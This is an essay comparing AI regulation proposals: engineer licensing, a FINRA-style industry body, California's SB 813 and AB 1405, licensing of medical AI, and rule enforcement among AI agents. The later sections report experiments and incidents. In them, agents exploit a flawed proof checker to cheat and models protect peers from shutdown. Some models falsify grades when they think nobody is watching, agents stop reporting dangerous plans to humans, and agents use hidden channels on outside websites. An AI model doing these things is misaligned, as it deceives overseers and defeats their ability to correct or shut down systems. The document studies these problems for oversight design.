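Sharma (2025), a law professor at Fordham University, thinks regulators should concentrate on the people who build AI instead of the companies or their products. One of her examples is the hundreds of AI tools that developers hastily released to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. A review of 62 of them found none fit for clinical use, because of basic errors in how researchers had trained or tested them. Hospitals were already using some of these tools. Sharma argues that engineers would have hesitated to sell these tools if they could have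 lost their livelihoods over such errors.

Under her plan, anyone who builds AI products for sale would need a licence, except academic researchers and open-source contributors, because they don't offer a service to the public. A federal board of engineers and lay members would grant the licences and decide what counts as AI engineering, such as whether it includes collecting training data.

The board and professional associations would also write the technical and ethical standards. Sharma bases this process on the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, which thousands of experts drafted, tested and opened to public criticism. She expects a profession to update its rules faster than a legislature could, but the manual took six years, and an AI developer can release many models in that time.

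Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer to the board, which would investigate and could hold a hearing. Penalties would range from fines and compulsory training to loss of the licence. The clinic's manager could complain for free, but she would first have to know which engineer to report, and hundreds of people may have worked on the model.

Sharma bases her answer on the 1981 collapse of a walkway at a Kansas City hotel, which killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe change to a part he was not managing, assuming that the colleague in charge of it would catch any mistake. The engineers' professional society held that whoever seals the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would apply the same rule to whoever gives an AI product its final approval. This would make a named person responsible, but a company could give the role to an engineer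 it was willing to lose.

A licence could also protect engineers from their employers. *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma 2023) compares an AI company with a hospital that wants to cut its budget but can't if the cuts would force its doctors to commit malpractice. An engineer told to skip a safety test could likewise refuse because she would lose her licence if she complied. This is probably the best argument for licensing individuals, since a company's own safety framework gives its staff no such protection. Licensing gives less reason to expect engineers to report each other, since many licensed doctors still keep quiet about incompetent colleagues.

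### A malpractice standard for AI

Sharma would also let injured people sue engineers for malpractice, even if they had never dealt with the engineers, and no contract could take away this right. If the profession's standards required engineers to record their decisions, as doctors do in their notes, people who sue would have a better chance of proving what went wrong. Sharma expects employers to pay for engineers' malpractice insurance, so there would be money to compensate victims.

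In return, courts would judge engineers by the customary practice of their field. Sharma thinks this would protect careful engineers from juries angry about a bad outcome. An engineer who held a minority view would also be protected if responsible experts supported it.

The clinic might lose more from this than it gained. A court can now find a practice careless even if every AI developer follows it, as one did with the tugboats that had no working radios. Under a malpractice standard, the court would have to defer to custom. If no developer ran the test the clinic's manager has in mind, her own expert might have to admit that skipping it was normal. Frakes and Jena found the same weakness in medical malpractice law. Sharma expects mandatory standards to make customary practice more careful, but that depends on how demanding the standards are, and engineers would help to write them.

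### Sharma's answers to two objections

Sharma accepts critics' complaints that licensing boards keep competitors out and fail to discipline members. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed professions, and cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. But she argues that silly rules for hair braiders don't discredit licensing everywhere. Even its harshest critics accept licensing where customers can't judge the quality of a service, as is the case with AI.

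It is also true of medicine, but medical boards have still used their power against competition. In Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise*, Allensworth said that licensing boards long resisted telemedicine and gave way only when the pandemic created huge demand for it.

Sharma would therefore give the board as many non-practising AI engineers as practising ones, have the government supervise it more actively, and rely on the FTC to bring antitrust cases, as it did against North Carolina's dental board. That board lost because it didn't meet the conditions that exempt a state board from antitrust law. But Sharma wants a federal board, and antitrust law generally doesn't apply to federal agencies, so Congress would have to write that antitrust safeguard into the law creating the board.

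Sharma blames weak discipline mainly on a lack of money, and wants Congress to fund the board properly and make its disciplinary process transparent. Law and Hansen's results support her view on funding, but Georgia's light sanctions for sexual misconduct suggest that lack of money is not the only cause. She would also appoint lay members with a particular interest in enforcement, but we can't tell from the evidence on medical boards whether that works.

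Her strongest remedy is to give enforcement to a separate agency such as the FTC, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces accounting standards. That would address the problem of engineers judging colleagues, which could be worse in AI than in medicine because many engineers on the board might work, or hope to work, for one of a handful of companies. But the profession would no longer police itself, which was a large part of the original plan.

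### A self-regulatory body for developers

Thomas (2026), a student at Harvard Law School, argues in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that the main problem is competition between companies, because a developer that spends longer on safety releases its models later and loses customers. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause. A rule that binds every developer would remove the disadvantage of spending longer on safety.

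His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for American brokers. More than 3,000 firms belong to it, because they can't otherwise trade securities for the public. Their fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as that of the SEC, the agency that supervises FINRA.

Congress would create a similar agency for AI and require every developer above certain levels of computing power, revenue and research spending to join the SRO. Thomas expects perhaps a dozen members. The SRO could be the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that every major American developer except xAI has joined. Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors whom the agency approved. A majority of FINRA's directors must come from outside the industry, but Thomas does not say who would have the majority on the AI board.

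The SRO would write the rules, and staff on loan from the developers would help draft the ones on audits. A major rule would need public comment and the agency's approval, with a deadline in months. A small change, such as an updated test, could take effect immediately, and the agency would have a limited time to suspend it. FINRA already works this way, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse its minor changes.

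Suppose a new model scored too high on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer would have to run further tests and send the results to the SRO, and bad results could block the release. If the developer released the model anyway, the SRO could suspend it, fine the company or, in an extreme case, bar it from operating. A broker can appeal against FINRA's penalties within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Thomas would give the new agency the final say over the AI body's rules and penalties.

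This protects a developer from unfair treatment, but the clinic needs someone to act when the SRO is too lenient. Thomas suggests that the agency could sue to suspend a model if the SRO did nothing, provided that Congress gave it that power. Without that power, only the developer could challenge the SRO's decisions, so the SRO would have the same reason to be lenient as a medical board whose decisions only doctors can appeal. The design should therefore treat the agency's power to sue as essential.

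The clinic's manager could comment on proposed rules, and Thomas wants strong protection for whistleblowers, but he describes no procedure for someone a model has harmed. FINRA does better for brokers' customers by running an arbitration service in which a broker must take part if the customer asks. An AI body could copy this service but would have to open it to parties that were never the developer's customers, such as the clinic.

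Thomas doesn't think lawsuits alone would be enough, because a catastrophe could bankrupt the developer and insurance would cover only part of the gap. He notes that the whole pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million. Sharma's plan has the same problem, since an engineer's malpractice policy might pay for the clinic's records but not for an epidemic.

### FINRA's failures

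In 1994 two economists noticed from published prices that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding quotes in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. FINRA's predecessor was supposed to police these dealers but had not stopped them, which is the kind of profitable leniency the DeMarzo model predicts. According to Thomas, the scandal led the SEC to require a more diverse board, with seats reserved for the public.

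The second failure was partly a failure of outside oversight. Bernard Madoff, who had once chaired Nasdaq, ran an investment fraud that collapsed in 2008. Thomas says it prompted FINRA to create an office for whistleblowers. But Harry Markopolos, an outside analyst, had been sending the SEC detailed warnings for years, and the SEC's own investigations missed the fraud. Complaining was easy, and the agency was independent of the brokers, but it lacked the skill or the will to follow up on his warnings.

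Thomas thinks an AI body could avoid some of this because it would have few members. A fraudster can hide among thousands of brokers, but an agency could watch a dozen AI companies closely. He admits that such a small group of powerful companies would also need stronger independent directors and an agency willing to step in.

He is less worried that the leading developers would write rules to keep out newcomers, since the cost of following rules is small next to the billions they already spend on computing. That is a good answer about costs, but a rule can keep out rivals without being expensive to follow. For instance, a ban on releasing powerful models for anyone to download would cost nothing to companies that only sell access to theirs, but could ruin a competitor that gives its models away. There could also be good safety reasons for the ban, so the agency would have trouble telling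 whether the developers who proposed it wanted safety or less competition.

### The Cato Institute's critique

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in 2026 that Congress can't simply copy FINRA, because the government has gradually taken over much of the self-regulation that made FINRA attractive. When Congress gave stock exchanges the power to govern themselves in 1934, the SEC was supposed to stay in the background. Its chairman, William O. Douglas, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use", but hoped never to use it.

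Douglas described the kind of threat in the DeMarzo model, but the threat didn't work as the model predicts. After the exchanges fell short in some areas, Congress gave the SEC much more power over their rules and penalties in 1975. The Cato Institute accepts that some of this was justified. The history suggests that a background threat was not enough for brokers, even though the SEC clearly could have carried it out.

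The Cato Institute also points to a constitutional problem. Congress generally can't give a private body power to coerce people unless public officials keep the final say. In an early ruling in a case brought by Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track procedure to expel the firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits. An AI body that could block a model worth billions would face similar challenges. Closer supervision by officials would make the body safer in court, but also slower and more like an ordinary agency.

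The Cato Institute proposes splitting AI oversight between several private bodies, each answering to an agency with expertise in its field. A body for cyberattacks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. The bodies could compete to develop better tests and audit each other's work. Either only the government could impose penalties or stop a release, or it would have to review the private bodies' decisions to do so before they took effect. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models for the federal government, would decide which models the system covered and set minimum standards for testing.

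Keeping penalties in public hands is sensible and would also reduce the harm a lenient private body could do. Splitting the bodies by risk is harder to defend for the most capable models, since the same model may be able to help with both a cyberattack and a pathogen. Its developer would then answer to several bodies, and might try to get the most lenient one to take charge of a risk that could fall under more than one of them. The Cato Institute mentions this danger. Someone harmed would also have to work out which body to approach, though that would be easy enough for the clinic.

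### Private regulators and California's verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed what they call regulatory markets, which would give competition a larger role. The government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum rate for a type of accident, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy regulation from one of these firms but could choose which. The firms would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government could withdraw the licence of any firm that failed to achieve the required results.

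Developers would have a reason to choose a lenient regulator, so the design depends on the government being able to spot one. Thomas objects that officials would have to run their own tests to check the private firms' results, which would duplicate the work. Officials could limit the duplication by rechecking a sample, as the American audit board does with company audits. A more serious difficulty is that nobody can measure how well a private regulator prevents a disaster that has never happened.

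He makes a similar criticism of a plan to protect developers from lawsuits if they join a government-certified private body. If the body lost its certificate because of one member's failure, every member would lose the protection, so members would have reason to watch each other. Thomas points out that this pressure would be weak in a body with few members, and the plan would allow such bodies for specialised uses of AI.

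California first considered a similar scheme. The bill digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that an early draft would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to rebut that presumption. A later draft, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, would instead have set up a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards.

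The law Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains neither the presumption nor the commission. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must write criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also hold working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Thomas had objected that an earlier draft gave the companies no direct role in setting standards, and the working groups partly address this objection.

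His other objection was that the scheme is voluntary, and developers still don't have to hire a verifier. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents this as flexibility. A developer that hires a verifier can pay it the market rate, but the payment can't depend on the result. The law gives verifiers no power to block a release and does not say what should happen if they find that a model is dangerous.

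The final text gives developers only a small benefit in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A jury could hear about the audit and still find the developer careless. An audit with bad results could help the clinic, if its lawyers could obtain it. This is much better for injured people than the early draft, but it gives developers less reason to hire a verifier.

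The state can revoke a verifier's approval. The agency's procedure for doing so must cover failure to follow appropriate standards, false statements in the verifier's application or reports, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and any other conduct that casts doubt on the verifier's integrity or competence. But the law creates no way for the public to complain about a verifier or a model.

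### California's register of auditors

A companion law, AB 1405, partly fills this gap. According to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 auditors must join a public register before they can audit an AI system's compliance with California law. Joining requires little more than a fee, some business details, a list of any certifications and a description of how the auditor works. The state doesn't test applicants, and it must tell the public that registration is not an endorsement.

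The rules on independence are more demanding. Auditors may not review their own work, so a firm could not design a developer's safety controls and then audit them, which was one of Desai's worries about the White House Accord. Auditors must also list what they did not examine, as she wanted, although only the developer is entitled to the report. One rule became weaker as the bill went through the legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only bars the people doing an audit from seeking or accepting a job with the developer until the audit is finished, so those who hope to work there soon afterwards have an obvious reason to be lenient.

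Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct on the agency's website. The agency "may investigate" but doesn't have to, and the law gives the person who made the report no right to challenge that choice. If the agency finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. The auditor first gets written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

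Licensed accountants can instead follow their profession's independence rules. If the agency decides that one has broken the law, it must refer the case to the state accountancy board, which must investigate.

SB 813's verifiers will also have to join the register if they audit compliance with state law, and outsiders can then report them. But SB 813 doesn't require verifiers to do that kind of audit, so a verifier that only assessed wider safety risks might stay off the register.

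### Licensing medical AI

Another proposal would license the AI system itself. In November 2025, Eric Bressman and colleagues published a plan to do this for AI that helps to treat patients. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, a system would first have to pass tests of medical competence and then work under supervision in approved hospitals, much as young doctors do. Its licence would specify which tasks it could perform, for which patients, and how independently. It would have to take updated tests every year.

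A new federal board would ideally run the scheme, but state medical boards could handle discipline. They would take complaints and could put a system on probation, require changes to it, or suspend or revoke its licence. Unlike the National Practitioner Data Bank, their database of disciplined systems would be open to the public. The supervising doctor and hospital would be liable for riskier tasks, and the developer for tasks the system performed more independently.

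Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel made a similar proposal in April 2026 for systems that treat patients with little or no supervision. Bergman told Penn LDI that such a system should score at least as well as the median human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam. A system that met this standard might take histories and suggest next steps at a rural clinic that had lost its doctors, but not prescribe drugs by itself. A new office in the federal health department, funded by developers' fees, would certify these systems. Bergman wants states to leave questions of competence to this office and concentrate on matters such as supervision and enforcement.

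Medical boards are an odd choice to discipline AI, since many already struggle to discipline doctors. Boards tend to be too lenient with doctors, but they might be too harsh on a system that replaces doctors, because it would be a competitor, as teeth whiteners were to North Carolina's dentists. Such a board would probably need a supervisor who could veto its decisions to keep its protection from antitrust law.

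In one respect, though, AI should be easier to discipline than doctors. It can take years to tell a dangerous doctor from an unlucky one. A single AI system might be used with thousands of patients a week, and a complaint about one consultation is evidence about how it treats all of them. A board that recorded complaints properly could spot a pattern quickly. But if the board suspended the system, every clinic using it would lose it on the same day, so the board might hesitate unless the clinics had another system or enough doctors to take over.

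### What it would cost an outsider to start a review

The table below lists the options each design would give the manager whose clinic lost its records. The last row instead assumes that a medical AI system had harmed one of her patients.

| Design | What she could do | Who decides whether to investigate | If they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma's licence | Report the engineer, or sue | The licensing board | No clear right of appeal, but she can still sue |
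| Thomas's self-regulatory body | Comment on proposed rules | The body or the supervising agency | No appeal described |
| SB 813's verifiers | Sue, and use any audit as evidence | The developer, by choosing whether to hire a verifier | No remedy in the law |
| AB 1405's register | Report the auditor online | The state agency | No appeal in the law |
| Licensed medical AI | Complain to a board | The board | No appeal described |

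AB 1405 has the simplest complaint procedure of these proposals, but it leads to a review of the auditor, not the model. If the developer never had the relevant safeguards audited, the manager has no auditor to report. Sharma's plan and the licensing of medical AI would let the manager complain more directly, but both rely on a board that could close the complaint at the first stage, as the GMC does with most complaints. Sharma says that medical boards let "all parties" appeal, but in the United States the patient is usually not a party.

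The manager would find it far harder to get the evidence than to file the complaint, because the developer holds the records of how it tested its model. Ontario deals with a similar problem by making the medical regulator hand over its file when a complainant asks for a review. Congress could add such a review to Sharma's plan or Thomas's. The reviewer would need the power to demand the developer's test records, and could keep trade secrets from the manager while using them to decide her case.

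Free reviews might attract a flood of complaints. If a chatbot had 500 million users and one in 10,000 complained each year, the reviewer would receive 50,000 complaints a year about a single product, almost four times as many as the GMC received about all British doctors in 2025. Many would concern the same few faults, so staff could group them and investigate each fault once. The reviewer could also prioritize people who had suffered serious harm and those who, like the clinic's manager, never agreed to use the product.

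## Communities of AI agents that enforce rules on each other

AI agents can also complain about AI systems, because many now work alongside other agents and can see what those agents do. An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. An agent community is a group of agents that share a workspace, market or forum and affect each other's results. In some communities, agents object when others break the rules, which is a crude form of self-regulation.

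The largest public example is Moltbook, a discussion site only for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that it has more than 2.8 million member agents, which post, comment and vote on each other's posts. According to Krebs on Security (2026), one agent reportedly found a bug in the site's code, and others then wrote and installed a fix.

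Agents on Moltbook also reprimand each other. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a study of 39,026 posts, about 18 percent of which urged other agents to do something. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that risky instructions were more likely than others to draw replies that enforced a norm. But a disapproving reply has few consequences for the poster, and the study examined what agents wrote, not whether they followed the instructions.

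Some communities of AI agents form without anyone planning them. Starting in May 2026, OpenAI's agents made nearly 15,000 edits to a German programmers' wiki and used it as a notice board, according to researchers cited in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Agents Hijacked A German Website Months Before Hugging Face Breach*.

### What happens when agents can punish each other

Economists often study rule enforcement with the public goods game. Each player gets some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows, and all players get an equal share of it, including those who put in nothing. With $n$ players, $e$ tokens each and a pool that grows $m$ times, a player who contributes $c_i$ ends up with

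$e - c_i + \dfrac{m}{n}\displaystyle\sum_j c_j$

Suppose four players have 20 tokens each, and whatever they contribute to a shared pool is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among them. If they all contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens. If one keeps his 20 while the others contribute everything, he ends up with 44, so he gains 12 by free-riding.

Suppose players can also punish each other after seeing the contributions, and each token spent on punishment takes three from its target. If the others spend five tokens between them, the free-rider drops to 29 and would have done better to contribute. But punishers lose the tokens they spend, so each would prefer someone else to do it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) calls this a second-order dilemma. People often punish anyway. In the human experiments that *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) uses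 as its benchmark, adding punishment raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that punishment can work on agents. The researchers trained a language model to run small organisations, in which a chief executive agent hires up to eight specialists. All the agents run on the same model, and training rewards them for the organisation's results instead of their own. The researchers then took versions of the model from different stages of training and tested them on games that the training had not included.

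When agents could punish each other, they contributed 94 to 97 percent of their tokens at every stage. Without punishment, contributions started at 49 percent, peaked at 81 percent, fell to 31 percent and ended at about 50 percent. In 71 percent of the later-stage games without punishment, nobody contributed anything in the final round. Training agents on a shared reward evidently did not make them contribute reliably when nobody could punish them. The researchers compared games with and without punishment, so we can't tell what would happen to a group that was used to punishment and then lost it.

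*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players* found the opposite. Its agents contributed between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens less in the final round when punishment was available, regardless of model size, probably because agents who contributed more were also punished more. The two results come from different models and set-ups, so neither shows what agents in general would do. Both could hold if punishment helps only when agents direct it at those who break the rules. The College of Physicians, for example, had ample power to punish but used it to jail a competitor.

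In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, AI agents chose each round between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports that people in a similar experiment voluntarily moved to the group with sanctions. The AI models designed to reason at length before answering tended to free-ride, while some ordinary models cooperated well. Newer models may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that better reasoning makes an agent a better member of a community.

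Agents have become better at sharing a limited resource, at least in simple tests. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti and colleagues had groups of agents share resources such as the fish in a lake, and even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54 percent of runs. In Zarov and colleagues' fishing game, agents asked for between 1.00 and 1.06 times the sustainable quota, and the fish never ran out. The game gave them the quota, which made the task easier. The agents never used their power to report each other, but none overfished by much, so we can't tell whether they would have reported a serious offender.

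Another of their tests shows what can happen to a rule that nobody enforces. Two of eight crew members had to leave a vessel so that the air would last for the other six. Crews could draw lots, but the result was not binding. With the final version of the model, 2 of the 30 crews drew lots. Most of the agents chosen refused to go, nobody else volunteered, and the air ran out.

### The mathematicians who cheated

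Agents had to deal with real cheating in an experiment that Google DeepMind published in September 2026. The Indian Express gives its title as *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes the set-up. A hundred agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on 71 mathematical problems. They had a public message board, private messages, a shared library of finished proofs and a channel for reporting bugs and concerns. Their instructions prohibited cheating.

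The agents solved 37 problems in the first hour. Then one of them found a flaw in the software that checked the proofs, and its fake proof went into the shared library, where others could copy it. Within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" all the remaining problems. Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) reports that nine agents exploited the flaw deliberately, five resisted at first and then gave in, 24 refused and in some cases reported the cheats, and 62 never noticed.

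Of the 38 agents that knew about the cheating, 24 acted against it. They checked suspicious proofs, warned others, organised a boycott and demanded that the organisers disqualify the cheats. The 63 percent rate is high for members of a group that had a reason to keep quiet, but it comes from a single experiment whose instructions clearly forbade cheating.

The protest achieved nothing because no outsider was ready to act on the complaints, even though complaining took almost no effort. According to Pplware's *IA da Google aprendeu a fazer batota ao resolver problemas matemáticos*, nobody was watching the complaints channel continuously, and the honest agents could not remove false results themselves.

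The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* reports that DeepMind's researchers recommend increasing penalties for repeated offences and letting members help make the rules, both of which are among Ostrom's principles. They also want developers to give agents communication channels that are attractive to use and that people can monitor, because agents without any may set up hidden ones. The experiment supports monitoring better than self-government, because it showed that agents can raise an alarm but did not test whether they would punish the right members if they had the power.

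### Do models report each other or protect each other?

Other experiments are less encouraging. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, in situations where doing the assigned task could lead to the shutdown of another model. Nobody told them to protect the other model, and they knew only about its past dealings with them. All eight sometimes protected it, for example by giving misleading answers or interfering with the shutdown. They did this more for models that had cooperated with them, but also for some that had not. In the most extreme case, the rate was 99 percent.

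Some of these models were assigned to grade others. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a model might grade a peer accurately when it thought people were watching, but falsify the scores when it thought they were not. This is more worrying for peer review than ordinary leniency, because a supervisor who checks the grader's work may see only accurate grades.

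Zarov and colleagues measured reporting directly by putting agents in three situations where others wanted to do something dangerous. The agents almost always refused to take part at every stage of training, but they became much less likely to tell a human as training went on.

| Situation | What the table counts | Early in training | Lowest point | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents could take control from a human committee | Runs with a report to an inspector or the committee | 100% | 7% or less | 7% or less |
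| A company wants engineers to sign a false safety report | Engineers who tell the regulator | 68% | 36% | 53% |
| Other agents plan a cyberattack | Runs with a report to the evaluation team | 77% | 0% | 0% |

The agents usually understood what was wrong. In the cyberattack test, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluation team in 97 to 100 percent of runs for most of training, even at stages when agents hardly ever did so. Surveys found a similar gap between recognizing a problem and reporting it among doctors, who often feared retaliation or thought a report would achieve nothing. Zarov and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a different explanation for their agents, which may have learned to neglect outsiders because training never rewarded them for reporting.

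Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that around 1,200 of OpenAI's agents worked together to cheat on tests in July 2026, and that their efforts included the attack on Hugging Face. In Cadena 3's *Lanzan líneas de contacto para que agentes de IA informen*, George Ingebretsen says investigators found that only five or six agents considered reporting it and none did. DeepMind's agents had a channel for complaints and clear instructions not to cheat, which may partly explain why they behaved differently.

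Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) reports that two hotlines for AI agents opened in September 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research and an investigator of the July attack, created one. The other takes reports from people as well as agents. The hotlines make reporting easier, but an agent that has learned to ignore outsiders may not use them.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes paying agents a bounty for reporting collusion if a person or an automated overseer confirms the report. Other agents could be assigned only to watch. The bounty would address the missing incentive, but two agents with the same owner could stage an offence to collect it, so the overseer would have to do more than confirm that a rule had been broken.

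Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, raises a broader objection in RBC-Ukraine's *"Гаряча лінія" для штучного інтелекту*. He warns that training agents to watch each other constantly could lead to total automated surveillance, and says developers should teach them good ways of working together instead. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026), however, argues that agents should be able to report wrongdoing even when this breaks a duty of confidentiality. Both concerns are reasonable. An agent that handles someone's medical records should probably report a planned attack, but it should not send every suspicion about its user to a stranger.

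### Striking off an agent

A medical tribunal can strike off a doctor because the register identifies him and he can't easily come back as somebody else, but an AI agent can often return under a new identity. On Moltbook, an agent registers with a digital key and doesn't have to be linked to a human operator. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that reputation systems also work only if agents can't start again under a new identity.

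It is also unclear whether a community should ban the agent, the model or the operator. The same model can run as thousands of agents with different instructions and memories. Banning one agent leaves its copies running, while banning the model also removes agents that did nothing wrong. By analogy with medicine, the best target may be the operator, because a person or company has a lasting legal identity and chose how to use the agent. This is an inference that no experiment described here has tested.

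A shared register could help agents enforce rules on each other. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for public registries where agents record their identity, rate each other and ask for independent checks of their work. Its contracts have run on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026, according to *AgentValve* (2026). But the ratings are easy to fake. *AgentValve* cites Xiong and colleagues, who found that ratings rarely include evidence that the rater ever dealt with the agent it rated. When the threshold for trusting an agent was set at a score of 90, one perfect rating was enough to lift the typical rated agent above it. Submitting that rating cost about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on another network.

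*AgentReputation* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) proposes giving each agent separate reputation records for separate kinds of work, much as doctors hold separate certificates for separate specialties. Each record would show how the work was verified. This should stop an agent from using a good record at fixing simple bugs to win a security audit job. The paper leaves some hard problems for future research, including how to measure the strength of a check and how a new agent can earn a reputation. A community that distrusts all newcomers deters banned agents from returning under new identities, but it also shuts out honest new agents.

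### Who pays when an agent does harm

An agent owns nothing that a court could take, so damages have to come from its owner or operator. The most concrete proposal in this area, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), would require an agent to deposit a bond before taking on a job. If the customer challenged the work within a set period and the parties couldn't settle the dispute automatically, a panel of human experts or AI agents would decide whether the agent lost its bond.

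The size of the bond is important. Suppose an agent gains $G$ by cheating, keeps the gain even if caught, and loses a bond $B$ with probability $p$. Cheating fails to pay only if

$pB > G$

If cheating brings in $100 and the panel catches one case in ten, the bond has to exceed $1,000 to deter it. When detection is poor, honest operators would have to tie up a lot of money to take on small jobs.

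The customer would also have to deposit a matching bond to make a challenge. This discourages frivolous complaints, but it could also deter customers who can't risk losing the money, just as the risk of paying the GMC's legal costs can deter patients. People outside the contract would be worse off because they would have no bond to claim. If an agent damaged the records of a clinic that never hired it, the clinic would have to sue the operator, if it could identify them.

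*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests a check closer to informed consent. An agent would need explicit approval from the person or company it acts for before making an irreversible or expensive commitment. This protects the agent's owner only if the agent describes the deal honestly, and it gives no veto to other people the deal might harm.

### When the judges are copies

Doctors who judge other doctors may share their loyalties, but they trained in different places and make different mistakes. Agents that run on the same model may share blind spots. Three independent reviewers that each miss 20 percent of bad proofs will all miss the same one only 0.8 percent of the time, but three copies that miss the same proofs will still let 20 percent through.

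DeepMind's hundred agents all ran on the same model, yet some cheated, some objected and most noticed nothing, so copies in different situations can check each other to some extent. A community could also use judges built by different companies. But *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that models from several developers protected their peers, so this may not be enough.

Human investigators already have to rely on AI for this kind of work. Mother Jones reports that outside investigators of the July attack depended heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, because reading the records by hand in the time available was "completely infeasible". They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught one. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic used AI to search 141,000 transcripts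 for incidents and missed a set of transcripts that contained another one. Neither case proves the AI was biased towards its peers, but both are good reasons for people to check a sample themselves.

### Withdrawing permission

In one respect, an agent is much easier to discipline than a doctor. A platform that controls an agent's access can suspend it immediately, without waiting for a tribunal, because a mistaken suspension doesn't take away the agent's livelihood. The mistake may still harm customers who depend on the agent, so they need some way to challenge the suspension. This reasoning comes from the comparison with doctors, not from tests of suspended agents.

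The power is useless when nobody knows the community exists. Researchers discovered the edits to the German wiki in late August, about three months after the edits began, by searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. ITPro reports that Reuters later described ten more websites that OpenAI's agents had used to communicate. A medical board can at least start from a list of the doctors it licenses. Anyone supervising agents needs a similar record of which ones are running and who operates them.

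### Appeals to a person

An agent can write an appeal in seconds at almost no cost, so money and fatigue, which stop many patients from complaining, are much smaller obstacles. The scarce resource is human reviewers' time. If one in 1,000 of Moltbook's 2.8 million agents appealed each day, there would be 2,800 appeals to review. At half an hour each, that would take 175 people working eight-hour days, and a malicious operator could double the number of appeals overnight.

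*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes reserving human review for expensive commitments. Contracts would name the arbitrators, specify what evidence counts and allow time to cancel, but the arbitrators could work "only at human speed". An agent might make thousands more deals while a person considered the first one. A delay before large payments become final would help, because the arbitrator could still reverse them.

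AI reviewers could handle the rest, with people rereading a random sample and any case in which someone outside the community says an agent harmed them. This borrows from the idea of auditing the complaints that GMC staff close. It would give outsiders priority over agents arguing about a rating and show whether the AI reviewers kept making the same mistake. It would not correct every error, so it suits small disputes better than serious ones.

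Human reviewers also need evidence they can trust. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, is drafting a framework that would require members to disclose certain incidents involving agents and keep detailed records of what went wrong. These requirements could preserve the most useful evidence until a reviewer asks for it. But the framework would bind only its members, and an operator who expects complaints has the least reason to join.
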